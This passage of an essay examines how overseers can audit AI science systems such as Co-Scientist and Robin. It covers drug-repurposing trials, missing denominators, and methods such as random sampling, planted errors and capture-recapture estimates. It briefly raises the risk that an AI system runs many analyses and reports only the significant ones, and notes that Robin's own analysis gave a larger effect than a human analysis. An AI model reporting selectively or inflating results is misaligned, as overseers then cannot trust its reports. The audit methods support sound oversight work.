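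An overseer can most easily look for an earlier version of a system's claim in the documents the system received, which are usually few enough to read. In this case, comparing the top hypothesis with the 2023 paper would have shown which half of the hypothesis was new.

### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system

A search of published papers cannot find unpublished work. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) reports that the company's AI agents found a previously unknown system in DNA databases "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The find came from sequence data rather than from connecting papers, but it raises the same question of novelty.

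Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes a search in which about 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, then picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them. One of those 20 systems combines a reverse transcriptase with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats, arranged like part of the gene-editing system CRISPR. Laboratory tests showed that the repeats are copied into short RNA molecules during phage infection. Nobody knows what the system does, and there is no evidence that it can edit genes.

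Earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase. Anthropic's narrower claim is that Claude appears to be the first to notice the repeats and the partner gene's protein.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, disputes this. According to Recul, he told CNN that his unpublished doctoral work describes the same patterns and that "It is essentially the same finding." His private Claude account held thesis drafts and his unpublished work on these systems. He does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says he cannot show that it did. He thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

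Outside scientists also questioned how independent the agents had been. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said such systems are good at "grunt work" when experts direct them. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed, because an agent had taken a broad direction and judged for itself what mattered in the data.

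Mestre's published record makes his account plausible. The research portal of Consorcio Madroño, a group of Spanish universities, lists a 2020 paper of his on predicting which genes work with retrons, stretches of bacterial DNA that encode a reverse transcriptase and other parts. It also lists a 2021 review of reverse transcriptases in bacteria and similar organisms. These titles show that he worked on closely related questions, but neither mentions a row of repeats, so they don't show that he found this system first.

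Both sides could be right about novelty, since Anthropic may have been the first to publish the pattern and Mestre the first to find it. Anyone with the sequences can check that the repeats exist, so someone deciding whether to study the system further hardly needs to know who found them first. But the question is very important to someone who takes the case as evidence of what AI agents can discover alone. Dated copies of Mestre's drafts could show who noticed the repeats first, and the agents' full prompts and logs would show how much help the agents had.

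## What happened when proposed connections were tested

A proposed connection may be false no matter who found it first, and few of the field's proposed treatments have reached a trial in patients. Elicit's *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025), an essay from a company that makes AI tools for reading papers, calls such cases "few and far between". The results of those trials are more mixed than the usual retellings suggest.

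### Fish oil for Raynaud's

The best-known test of Swanson's first proposal is *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). In this double-blind trial, 32 patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil, containing a total of 6.6 grams of omega-3 fatty acids, or olive oil as a placebo. The researchers exposed the patients to cold and timed how long it took for blood flow in a finger to stop. In the fish oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes after six weeks.

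Some patients had primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, while others had secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease such as scleroderma. The researchers concluded that fish oil helped only the primary form. Among patients with primary Raynaud's who had an attack in the first test, 5 of 11 on fish oil had none at a later visit, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil.

The paper gives a p-value of 0.05 for that comparison, but Fisher's exact test, a common choice for such small groups, gives 0.16. The result for finger blood pressure looks stronger. In the coldest water bath, pressure was 32 mm Hg higher in the primary patients on fish oil than in those on olive oil (p = 0.02). But the researchers measured pressure and flow at five temperatures and several visits, which made it more likely that at least one result would look good by chance.

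The lack of benefit in secondary Raynaud's is weak evidence too. At least 20 of the 32 patients had the primary form, which left at most 12 with the secondary form, split between two groups. Fish oil could have helped them quite a lot without the trial detecting it.

The trial also did not test Swanson's whole argument. The researchers said they tried fish oil because of its effect on how blood vessels respond to a poor blood supply, and their summary includes no measurement of blood viscosity. Fish oil may therefore help for a reason that has little to do with the link Swanson found. The small trial was encouraging, but it measured attacks in a laboratory rather than how often patients had them at home.

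### Magnesium for migraine

Clinical trials of Swanson's magnesium proposal had mixed results, although Elicit's essay states that they supported it. Two trials published in the same journal in 1996 reached opposite conclusions.

In *Prophylaxis of migraine with oral magnesium*, Peikert, Wilimzig and Köhne-Volland gave 81 patients either 600 milligrams of magnesium a day or a placebo for 12 weeks. Between the period before treatment and the last four weeks, the frequency of attacks fell by 41.6 per cent in the magnesium group and 15.8 per cent in the placebo group. Attacks did not become significantly shorter or milder. Nearly a fifth of the magnesium group had diarrhoea, so some of them may have guessed what they were taking.

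In *Magnesium in the prophylaxis of migraine*, Pfaffenrath, Wessely and colleagues used a different magnesium salt at a slightly lower dose. They counted patients as responders if the duration or intensity of their migraines fell by at least half. They planned to enrol 150 patients but stopped after an interim analysis of 69, because 10 of 35 had responded to magnesium and 10 of 34 to the placebo. The number of attacks did not differ between the groups either.

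The second trial does not rule out a benefit. With groups of that size, the true difference in response could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 percentage points in favour of the placebo to about 21 in favour of magnesium. The salt, the dose, the choice of outcome and chance could each explain part of the disagreement between the trials. A modest benefit for some patients seems more likely than not, but the trials do not justify treating magnesium as a settled right answer in a rediscovery test.

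### Oestrogen and Alzheimer's disease

Before Smalheiser and Swanson published *Linking estrogen to Alzheimer's disease* in 1996, other researchers had reported that women who took oestrogen after the menopause developed Alzheimer's less often. Smalheiser and Swanson looked for biological links that might explain such protection, and drew attention to several that deserved study, including oestrogen's activity as an antioxidant. Retellings often list oestrogen among the field's discoveries, as if the two had been the first to propose it for Alzheimer's.

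The reports they started from looked strong. In one study from the same year, Tang, Jacobs and colleagues followed 1,124 older women in New York. Alzheimer's developed in 5.8 per cent of those who had taken oestrogen and 16.3 per cent of those who had not.

Randomised trials did not find that oestrogen slows or prevents dementia. Mulnard, Cotman and colleagues (2000) gave oestrogen or a placebo for a year to 120 women who already had mild to moderate Alzheimer's, and oestrogen did not slow the disease. The Women's Health Initiative Memory Study then tested whether hormones prevent dementia in women aged 65 or older. Among 4,532 women, 40 of those on oestrogen plus a progestin developed probable dementia, compared with 21 on placebo, about twice the risk. Among a separate 2,947 women, 28 of those on oestrogen alone developed it, compared with 19 on placebo, a difference that could be due to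 chance.

These trials counted dementia of all kinds and enrolled women well past the menopause, so they do not show what earlier treatment would do. But they make it very unlikely that giving hormones to women over 65 prevents dementia. Women who chose to take oestrogen in the earlier studies were probably already healthier and better educated, and statistical adjustment did not fully correct for this.

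None of this refutes the links Smalheiser and Swanson listed. Oestrogen can be an antioxidant and still raise the risk of dementia through, for example, its effects on blood vessels. An overseer who checked each link in 1996 could have found them all sound.

The proposed connection between indomethacin and Alzheimer's disease remains unresolved. De Jong, Jansen and colleagues (2008) gave 51 patients with the disease either indomethacin or a placebo for a year. The indomethacin group declined slightly less, but the difference was far from statistically significant, and the trial was too small to settle the question.

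### Baricitinib for COVID-19

The most successful recent case began in January 2020, when the company BenevolentAI searched for existing drugs that might treat the new coronavirus. Its researchers used a knowledge graph, a network of relations between drugs, genes and diseases that software had extracted from papers and combined with other data. They looked for drugs that block AAK1, a protein that helps viruses enter cells. According to Elicit, they screened 378 candidates within two days and narrowed the list to six. They chose baricitinib, an approved arthritis drug, partly because it was relatively safe.

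Three large trials followed.

| Trial | Patients | Deaths within 28 days, baricitinib | Deaths within 28 days, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 (with remdesivir in both groups) | 1,033 | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| COV-BARRIER | 1,525 | 8% | 13% |
| RECOVERY | 8,156 | 12% | 14% |

In ACTT-2, the first trial, median recovery took seven days instead of eight, and the difference in deaths was not statistically significant. Elicit describes this trial's effect as large. COV-BARRIER missed its main goal of reducing the share of patients whose illness progressed, but found a large difference in deaths. RECOVERY estimated a 13 per cent reduction in the death rate among patients, most of whom also received steroids. When its researchers pooled nine trials, they estimated a reduction of about 20 per cent. Baricitinib therefore almost certainly reduces deaths from severe COVID-19 by a moderate amount.

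Baricitinib may work for a different reason than the one that led BenevolentAI to it. The drug also blocks JAK1 and JAK2, two proteins that drive inflammation, which is why doctors use it for arthritis. BenevolentAI's researchers mentioned this as a second advantage. When Hoang, Pino and colleagues (2021) infected eight macaques with the virus and treated four of them, the drug reduced inflammation in the lungs but did not reduce the amount of virus the animals shed. The experiment was very small, but its result fits the finding that steroids, which also suppress inflammation, save lives in the same disease. A search for anti-inflammatory drugs alone might have found baricitinib too.

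The case also illustrates how often plausible proposals fail. By the time RECOVERY reported on baricitinib, it had found no reduction in deaths with hydroxychloroquine, lopinavir–ritonavir, azithromycin, convalescent plasma, colchicine or aspirin. Each had a published rationale and enough expert support to be tested in a very large trial.

### Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs

On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two AI systems that propose treatments, Co-Scientist from Google and Robin from the non-profit FutureHouse. All the new evidence comes from cells or organoids (small clumps of cells grown to resemble an organ). The proposed treatments would still need preclinical and clinical testing, according to Nature Asia's press release on both papers, *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

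*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2026) describes three tests on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. In the first, oncologists picked five drugs from Co-Scientist's 30 top-ranked proposals for repurposing drugs. Three of the five (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory.

A drug that works on cells in a dish may not be safe or effective in patients, and two of the three had problems that a test of cell survival would not reveal. Binimetinib inhibited most of the leukaemia cell lines at only 2 nanomolar, but an earlier phase II trial had found limited benefit in heavily pretreated patients. Gottweis and colleagues point out that Co-Scientist proposed it for newly diagnosed patients instead. Later in the same paper, however, they present frail, heavily pretreated patients as a promising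 niche that the system identified for the drug. The manufacturer of cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug, withdrew it in 2001 after it caused fatal muscle damage.

In the second test, the researchers asked for candidates with no earlier preclinical evidence in leukaemia and gave the system no expert feedback. Experts again chose which candidates to test, and one of the three they chose, KIRA6, inhibited leukaemia cells. The researchers emphasise that inhibiting TK6, a non-leukaemia cell line, took 18 times as much KIRA6 as inhibiting KG-1a, one of the four leukaemia lines. The results for the other three leukaemia lines look much less promising.

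| Cell line | Type | KIRA6 needed for half the maximum effect |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 nM |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 nM |
| TK6 | Non-leukaemia control | 180 nM |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 nM |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 nM |

Two of the four leukaemia lines needed more of the drug than the control cells did. The gap for KG-1a may reflect a real weakness of that type of leukaemia, as the researchers suggest, but picking the best of four lines tends to produce a favourable gap anyway. KIRA6 is also experimental, so it lacks the safety record that makes repurposing attractive.

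The third test covered seven drug combinations. The drugs mostly reinforced each other in MOLM-13 cells, but in KG-1a cells some reinforced each other and others weakened each other. A single success count would hide this difference between the cell lines.

### Targets for liver fibrosis

Liver fibrosis is the build-up of scar tissue in a damaged liver. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, asked Co-Scientist for hypotheses about epigenomic changes, which alter gene activity but not the DNA sequence. They then treated liver organoids with drugs that block three of the targets it suggested. Drugs against HDAC and BRD4 reduced fibrosis without harming the cells, but the drug against DNMT1 was toxic and did not reduce fibrosis.

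Only this experiment compared the AI's choices with a human's. One of the researchers, Gary Peltz, chose two other epigenomic targets after reviewing the literature, and neither worked. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) presents the result as two successes out of three for the AI and none out of two for the scientist.

A comparison group of two provides little evidence, though it is better than none. If two of the five targets work and the five are split at random into a group of three and a group of two, both working targets will land in the group of three 30 per cent of the time. Peltz also chose targets other than the three from Co-Scientist, so the comparison was unfair to him if he would have named HDAC or BRD4 himself.

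He might well have done so, because *BRD4 is a novel therapeutic target for liver fibrosis* (Ding, Hah and colleagues, 2015) had already identified the target. The organoid result is therefore useful confirmation of an existing idea in a human model, but it provides little evidence about the system's ability to find new ones.

The success rate also depends on whether one counts drugs or targets. Guan and colleagues tested three drugs against BRD4 and one against each of the other two targets. Four of the five drugs worked (80 per cent), but they covered only two of the three targets (67 per cent). The three BRD4 drugs act in the same way, so their results are close to one piece of evidence.

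Another limit is that the experiment tested only whether the drugs prevent scars from forming, because the researchers added each drug at the same time as TGFβ, the substance that triggers scarring. Most people who need treatment already have scars. Guan and colleagues note that many drugs with promising preclinical results against liver fibrosis have failed in clinical trials.

### Robin and dry macular degeneration

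Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, gave their system only the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a common cause of blindness. The system read 151 papers, proposed ten disease mechanisms, and chose one to target. Cells at the back of the eye swallow waste from the light-sensing cells, and Robin proposed using drugs to make them swallow more. It then read about 400 papers and proposed 30 candidate drugs.

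Ghareeb and colleagues tested the top five candidates in Robin's own ranking, so human selection played a smaller part here than in the leukaemia work. It still had an indirect influence, because the language model that ranked the candidates in a tournament used instructions based on experts' judgements of earlier pairs. On average, about seven of the model's top ten were also in the experts' top ten. The model can therefore imitate the experts, but nobody has checked whether the experts' favourites are more likely to work.

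One of the five, Y-27632, increased swallowing in a line of human eye cells. This was not very surprising, because Robin's literature search had found a paper reporting the same effect. In a second round, the researchers tested ten more candidates, and ripasudil performed best. Doctors in Japan already use ripasudil for glaucoma, and it blocks ROCK, the same protein that Y-27632 blocks.

The size of ripasudil's effect is uncertain. Robin's analysis found a 7.5-fold increase, while a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. Reporting only the first figure would mislead readers about how promising the drug is. The researchers also used ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632, so the test does not show that it is the stronger drug, and they say that a proper comparison would need more doses. The test measured how well cells swallowed fluorescent beads coated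 with bacterial material, because the fragments of light-sensing cells that Robin had suggested were harder to get.

The published claims have become more careful. The abstract of the 2025 preprint described "a novel treatment", while the abstract of the *Nature* version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), described "promising therapeutic candidates". FutureHouse added an update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), saying that the *Nature* version includes tests on primary human eye cells, which are closer to a patient's own cells than a long-established cell line is. FutureHouse also mentions another candidate there, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm.

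Nobody has yet reported testing whether ripasudil preserves sight in patients with dry macular degeneration. Even if the drug makes cells take up more waste, that may not slow the disease.

### The missing denominators

A success rate needs a numerator and a denominator, and the papers make the second surprisingly hard to find.

| Test | Proposed | Chosen and tested | Successful | Comparison group |
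|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, first round | 30 shown to experts; total not reported | 5, by oncologists | 3 | No other drugs |
| Leukaemia, no expert input | Not reported | 3, by experts | 1 | No other drugs |
| Leukaemia combinations | Not reported | 7; selection not described | No single count | No other combinations |
| Liver fibrosis | Apparently 15 top-ranked | 3 targets, by experts | 2 | 2 human-chosen targets, none successful |
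| Robin, first round | 30 | 5, from the top of its ranking | At least 1 | Untreated cells |
| Robin, second round | Not reported | 10 | At least 1 | Untreated cells |

The Robin preprint reports five tests in the first round, but FutureHouse's own announcement gives ten. The preprint's list of materials has 21 compounds, two of which the researchers used together, for a total of 20 treatments. That would fit two rounds of ten better than rounds of five and ten. The extra five may have an innocent explanation, such as pilot experiments, but a reader can't calculate a success rate without knowing what happened to them.

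Retellings of a result tend to leave out how many candidates there were. The abstract of the liver preprint, *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Inchai and colleagues, 2025), reports that "two of the three" recommended drugs worked, but the abstract of the journal version mentions only the two. *Eye on AI* (American Association for Cancer Research, 2026) describes a panel of 30 experts judging the leukaemia proposals, apparently a misreading of the fact that experts judged 30 proposals. Its readers would see three successes out of five but not learn that the five came from a longer list.

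In the first leukaemia round, three of the 30 proposals worked, two failed, and nobody tested the other 25. The success rate for all 30 could therefore be anywhere from 10 per cent, if the untested ones would all have failed, to 93 per cent, if they would all have worked. The 30 came from a much longer list. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) advertises that the system can explore "thousands of research directions", and nobody has reported results for a random sample of them.

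The same problem affects the whole field. If 200 teams each tested one proposal and 2 per cent of the proposals worked, about four teams would have an impressive success to announce, and readers would hear much less about the other 196. An overseer who knows only that baricitinib worked cannot tell whether the method behind it succeeds half the time or once in 50 attempts.

Because the oncologists chose which drugs to test, it is harder to know how much credit Co-Scientist deserves. They preferred drugs that act on several pathways and already had some laboratory evidence in leukaemia. People who can recognise such drugs might have picked three good ones out of five from a list made without Co-Scientist. To find out, researchers could mix the system's proposals with drugs drawn at random from the same pool of approved drugs, hide which are which, and have the same oncologists choose from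 the mixed list.

Assays that are easy to pass also make success look more common. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes that both *Nature* papers tested fairly straightforward hypotheses, that a given drug would work for a given disease. Many cancer drugs will harm leukaemia cells in a dish at some concentration because they work by killing dividing cells.

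Suppose that 5 of 100 candidates would help patients and that an assay passes 80 per cent of those. If it also passes 30 per cent of the useless ones, about 33 candidates pass, and 4 of them, or 12 per cent, would help patients. If a less strict assay passes the same 4 but also 60 per cent of the useless ones, 61 candidates pass and only 7 per cent of them would help. A laboratory using the second assay would report almost twice the success rate from a less informative test. Testing a random set of drugs in the same assay would show the problem, since most of them would pass too.

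*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik 2026), from Zitnik's group at Harvard, calls the path from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal." As a partial remedy, it proposes that AI systems keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. Such a record would help most if it also listed untested hypotheses and the reasons for not testing them.

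### Health records

After reading the papers and before running an experiment, an overseer can often test a claim against existing data. For example, if thousands of people have taken a drug for one disease, their medical records may show whether they developed another disease less often.

The result of a test can depend on which patients are compared. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a network of drug targets and disease genes to identify sildenafil (Viagra) as a candidate for treating Alzheimer's disease. In insurance records covering 7.2 million people, those who took it had a 69 per cent lower risk of Alzheimer's. But men with a prescription for Viagra are likely to be healthier and more active than other men of their age. Desai, Mahesri and colleagues (2022) studied patients with pulmonary hypertension, a serious lung condition, and compared those who took sildenafil or a similar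 drug with those who took a different class of drug for the same condition. The difference in risk between these groups was about 1 per cent, which chance could easily explain.

A positive result from health records is therefore weak evidence unless the comparison group had the same illness and a similar reason for treatment. Positive results can mislead, as they did in the oestrogen studies. A negative result can be more useful. If many patients took a relevant dose for long enough and did no better than similar patients on another drug, a large benefit is unlikely. The drug could still have a small benefit, or help a kind of patient who rarely gets it. For fish oil, records would be nearly useless because people buy it without a prescription.

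### Gene-expression data

Another test compares the genes that are unusually active or inactive in a disease with the genes that a drug makes more or less active in cells. If the drug shifts most of these genes in the opposite direction from the disease, it might be a treatment. Public collections such as LINCS, which was involved in the robot experiments on drug-gene claims, make it easy to run this test on thousands of compounds.

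The drug may reverse a change that helps the body cope, as with the discovery patterns of Hristovski and colleagues. The cells in the collection may also come from the wrong tissue, or the dose may be too high for any patient to tolerate.

Dudley, Sirota and colleagues (2011) used this method to propose topiramate, an epilepsy drug, for inflammatory bowel disease, and it reduced bowel damage in rats. Crockett, Schectman and colleagues (2014) then checked insurance records of people with the disease who had taken topiramate or other epilepsy drugs for other reasons, and found no reduction in flares with topiramate. Although this evidence did not come from a trial, it made an expensive trial much less attractive.

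A match between a drug and a disease is therefore mostly useful for deciding what to examine next. The lack of a match is even weaker evidence against a claim. For example, fish oil could relieve Raynaud's by changing the stiffness of red blood cells, which have no nucleus and so no gene activity of this kind to measure.

### Genetic evidence on causation

Mendelian randomization uses genetic data to help determine whether one thing causes another or merely accompanies it, the question on which the oestrogen hypothesis failed. People inherit gene variants more or less at random, so those born with a variant that slightly raises some substance in the blood resemble the treatment group in a lifelong trial. If they get a disease more often, the substance probably contributes to it.

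For the Raynaud's claim, a researcher could look for genetic variants that make blood more viscous and see whether people who carry them have more Raynaud's. If viscous blood is only a by-product of the disease, the variants should make no difference. The method needs variants that could affect Raynaud's only through viscosity, and these may not exist. A variant that also narrows small blood vessels would give a misleading positive result.

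During the pandemic, one genetic study produced both a good treatment lead and a poor one. Pairo-Castineira, Clohisey and colleagues (2020) compared 2,244 critically ill COVID-19 patients with people from the general population. The genetic evidence suggested that high activity of the gene TYK2 made severe disease more likely. This supported using the drug baricitinib, which blocks proteins in the same family as TYK2. Low activity of IFNAR2, which helps cells respond to interferon, also appeared to increase the risk, which suggested giving patients extra interferon. But ACTT-3, a trial with 969 hospital patients, found no benefit from interferon. The IFNAR2 finding may still be right, because a gene acts from the first hour of an infection, while patients in hospital got interferon days later.

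Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, found that drug mechanisms with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first human trials to approval as those without it. Most mechanisms with genetic support still failed, and many drugs without it do reach patients. A negative genetic result is informative if the study is large and the variants change the substance substantially, but almost uninformative if they barely change it.

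These analyses are becoming very easy to run. *MR-MAS* describes a set of AI agents that plan a Mendelian randomization study, prepare the data, run the analysis, interpret the result and draft the paper. An overseer can now get a genetic check on almost any claim that involves a measurable substance. But the system that made the claim could also run many such analyses and report only the significant ones, so the overseer should choose the analysis before seeing any results.

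The data used to test a claim must also differ from the data behind it. If the papers supporting the claim used the same biobank as the genetic check, or the same insurance database as the health-records check, a positive result mostly repeats what the papers already found. The overseer needs to know which data sets the papers used and should pick a different one.

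## Auditing by samples and planted cases

A synthesis may contain thousands of statements, and an overseer has time to check only some of them. Checking a random sample shows roughly how many of the others are wrong. Planted cases, which are items with known answers hidden among the real ones, show how many errors the checkers miss.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an overseer picks 300 statements at random, checks each against its source and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random checks find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 checks, this is about 5 per cent if p is 1 per cent, and about two in ten million if p is 5 per cent. The usual 95 per cent bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have a 5 per cent chance, so

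n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, or 1 per cent for 300 clean checks. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have had more than 30 patients. If the sample contains one error, the 3 becomes about 4.7 and the bound for 300 checks rises to 1.6 per cent. With two errors, the figures are about 6.3 and 2.1 per cent.

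The rule assumes that errors are independent, but statements from the same report often share mistakes. If the 300 statements come from only three reports, and errors within a report have a correlation of 0.05, the sample is equivalent to about 50 independent checks and the bound is 6 per cent. The rule also assumes that the checker notices every error. A checker who notices 60 per cent of errors and finds none in the sample has shown only that the error rate is probably below 1.7 per cent.

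An upper bound is also a poor estimate of the error rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such bounds out of caution can lead to worse decisions later. For example, if checks have found no errors in either of two systems, the bound is 1 per cent for the one checked 300 times and 10 per cent for the one checked 30 times.

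The paper recommends including prior knowledge in the estimate. Suppose audits of similar systems found error rates of around 20 per cent, and the overseer gives this experience the weight of 20 earlier checks with four errors. Adding 300 clean checks gives four errors in 320 checks, or 1.25 per cent. This best estimate is higher than the supposedly cautious bound.

### Checking the statements that matter most

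A synthesis of 10,000 statements could pass this audit with 100 errors in it. If a decision depends on one particular statement, there is a 3 per cent chance that the sample includes it.

That claim is also unlikely to be typical. In the Kosmos audit, statements that combined or interpreted findings were wrong more often than the others. If one statement in 100 is a cross-literature claim, a sample of 300 will include about three of them, and finding no errors in those three rules out only error rates above 63 per cent. Even if the 1 per cent bound applied to every kind of statement, a conclusion that depends on 20 statements all being correct could still have an 18 per cent chance of resting on at least one error.

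The overseer should therefore ask whether the conclusion would change if a given statement were false. The fish oil claim depends on whether fish oil raises or lowers blood viscosity, but not on how many people have Raynaud's. The overseer can then check every essential statement and only a sample of the rest, as in this invented audit of 100 statements.

| Kind of statement | In the report | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors in the report |
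|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 20 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Supporting | 180 | 50 | 5 | 18 |
| Background | 800 | 30 | 1 | 27 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 49 |

Scaling up each row separately gives an overall error rate of about 5 per cent. This is lower than the 10 per cent found in the 100 checks because the audit concentrated on the statements with the most errors. The estimate is rough, since more than half of it comes from a single error in a background statement. The four errors in essential statements matter more, and a simple random sample of 100 statements would have had about a two-in-three chance of missing all of them.

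The overseer should still check some background statements at random, because people misjudge what an argument depends on. For example, a statement about dose may look like background even when the argument depends on whether a patient could take that much.

### Planted errors

Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting errors in 1972 as a way to estimate how many defects remain in a computer program, according to Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*. Suppose an overseer plants 20 errors in a synthesis, and reviewers who do not know about them catch 18, along with 45 real errors. The reviewers caught 90 per cent of the planted errors. If they also caught 90 per cent of the real ones, there were 45 / 0.9 = 50 real errors, and five are still there. (The overseer must then remove the two planted errors that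 nobody caught.)

With so few planted errors, the estimate is rough. Catching 18 of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 68 to 99 per cent, so the real total could be between about 46 and 66. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, works through a similar case with 80 real errors and 20 planted ones. If a tester finds 25 errors and five of them are planted, the estimate is exactly 80. If six of the 25 are planted, the estimate falls to 63, and if four are, it rises to 105.

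The method also assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find. Briand and colleagues cite an objection by Musa and co-authors that planted defects are much easier to find. If the reviewers in the first example caught 90 per cent of the planted errors but only 60 per cent of the real ones, 30 real errors remain instead of the estimated five.

Whoever designs the planted errors largely decides how hard they are to find. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors in scientific papers, had AI models generate errors that would invalidate a paper's claims, then filtered out the invalid and easy ones. Since 39 per cent of one model's errors and 7 per cent of another's passed the filter, a reviewer's score on those errors reflects the filter as well as the reviewer's skill.

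Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, had to replace the first set of planted errors because AI models caught them too easily. The final set had 100 errors, some made by deleting text, in ten psychology papers. The best of 11 systems caught 71, and all 11 together caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

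All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a paper's statement that the researchers reported all their measures and exclusions. This gap is worrying for anyone auditing a synthesis, because leaving out contrary trials can do more damage than misquoting one. When planting errors, an overseer should therefore delete some evidence as well as alter some sentences.

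Catch rates also vary a lot by type of error. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, in 30 recent papers. On the astrophysics papers, the coding agent Claude Code with detailed instructions caught 91 per cent of numerical errors but only 27 per cent of citation errors, such as reversing a cited paper's conclusion. The team's own system, Skepthical, which always retrieves the cited papers, caught 47 per cent of these citation errors. It had no such lead on machine-learning papers, perhaps because the models' training data already covered that literature well.

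An overseer therefore needs a separate catch rate for each type of error. If a reviewer who catches 27 per cent of citation errors finds 12, the estimated total is about 45. Mistakenly using the catch rate for numerical errors would give an estimate of 13.

Zubeldia and colleagues also gave each system clean copies of the papers to measure false alarms. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10 per cent. The clean copies had no planted errors but could still contain real mistakes, as published papers do. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) points out that automatic scoring can reliably determine whether a system caught a planted error, but not whether the other problems it flags are real.

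In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them. The checker also caught 60 per cent of 90 planted mistakes. If it caught real mistakes at the same rate, as Mills's method assumes, the 60 papers would contain about 438 mistakes, or roughly seven each.

Human reviewers also need to be tested with planted errors. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* read papers with nine major planted errors each and found an average of only 2.6 to 3.0 of them. An overseer's checkers should do better, because comparing one statement with one source is much easier than looking for any error in a whole paper. But if they caught only 30 per cent of errors, 300 checks that found none would put an upper bound of 3.3 per cent on the error rate, instead of 1 per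 cent.

### Estimating missed errors from overlap

An overseer who doubts that planted errors resemble real ones can have two reviewers look for errors separately and compare their lists. For example, the first might find 30 errors and the second 24, with 18 on both lists.

| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found it | 18 | 12 |
| First reviewer missed it | 6 | 4 (estimated) |

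The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30 errors, or 60 per cent. If the two work independently, the second should also have found about 60 per cent of the errors that the first missed. The second found six of those, so the first missed about ten, and about four are on neither list. The estimated total is therefore 40, which is also n₁n₂/m, where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of errors on both. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) favours a version by Chapman that corrects for small samples, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives 39.8 here.

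Independence usually fails because some errors are easier to spot than others. Suppose a synthesis has 20 easy errors, which each reviewer finds 90 per cent of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each finds 10 per cent of the time. Each reviewer will find about 20 errors, with about 16 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 24, so the reviewers appear to have missed hardly any errors when they missed about 16 of the 40.

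Different search styles cause the opposite mistake, an estimate that is too high. If one reviewer checks numbers and the other checks citations, their lists will barely overlap. The same happens if a program fails to recognise that two reviewers have described one error in different words. In the example above, missing three of the 18 matches would raise the estimated total from 40 to 48. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes a parallel in ecology, where errors in reading an animal's DNA create "ghost" individuals that nobody catches again, which inflates the population estimate.

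Briand and colleagues tested several overlap formulas on software requirements documents with known defects, which NASA professionals had inspected. The estimates were usually too low, and no formula was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the typical error of the best formulas was 5 to 16 per cent. El Emam and Laitenberger later found in simulations that the two-person estimate can still help decide whether to inspect a document again, which requires less accuracy than estimating how many defects remain.

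Using more AI reviewers does not solve the problem if they all miss the same things. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine screenings of papers for a review, some done by people and some by language models. Of the 316 papers that proved eligible, seven were found by only one screening, which was a human one in every case. The 316 do not include any eligible papers that every screening missed. Similarly, an overlap estimate based on Litvak's 11 systems could not count omissions that none of the systems could detect.

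### Decoy literatures
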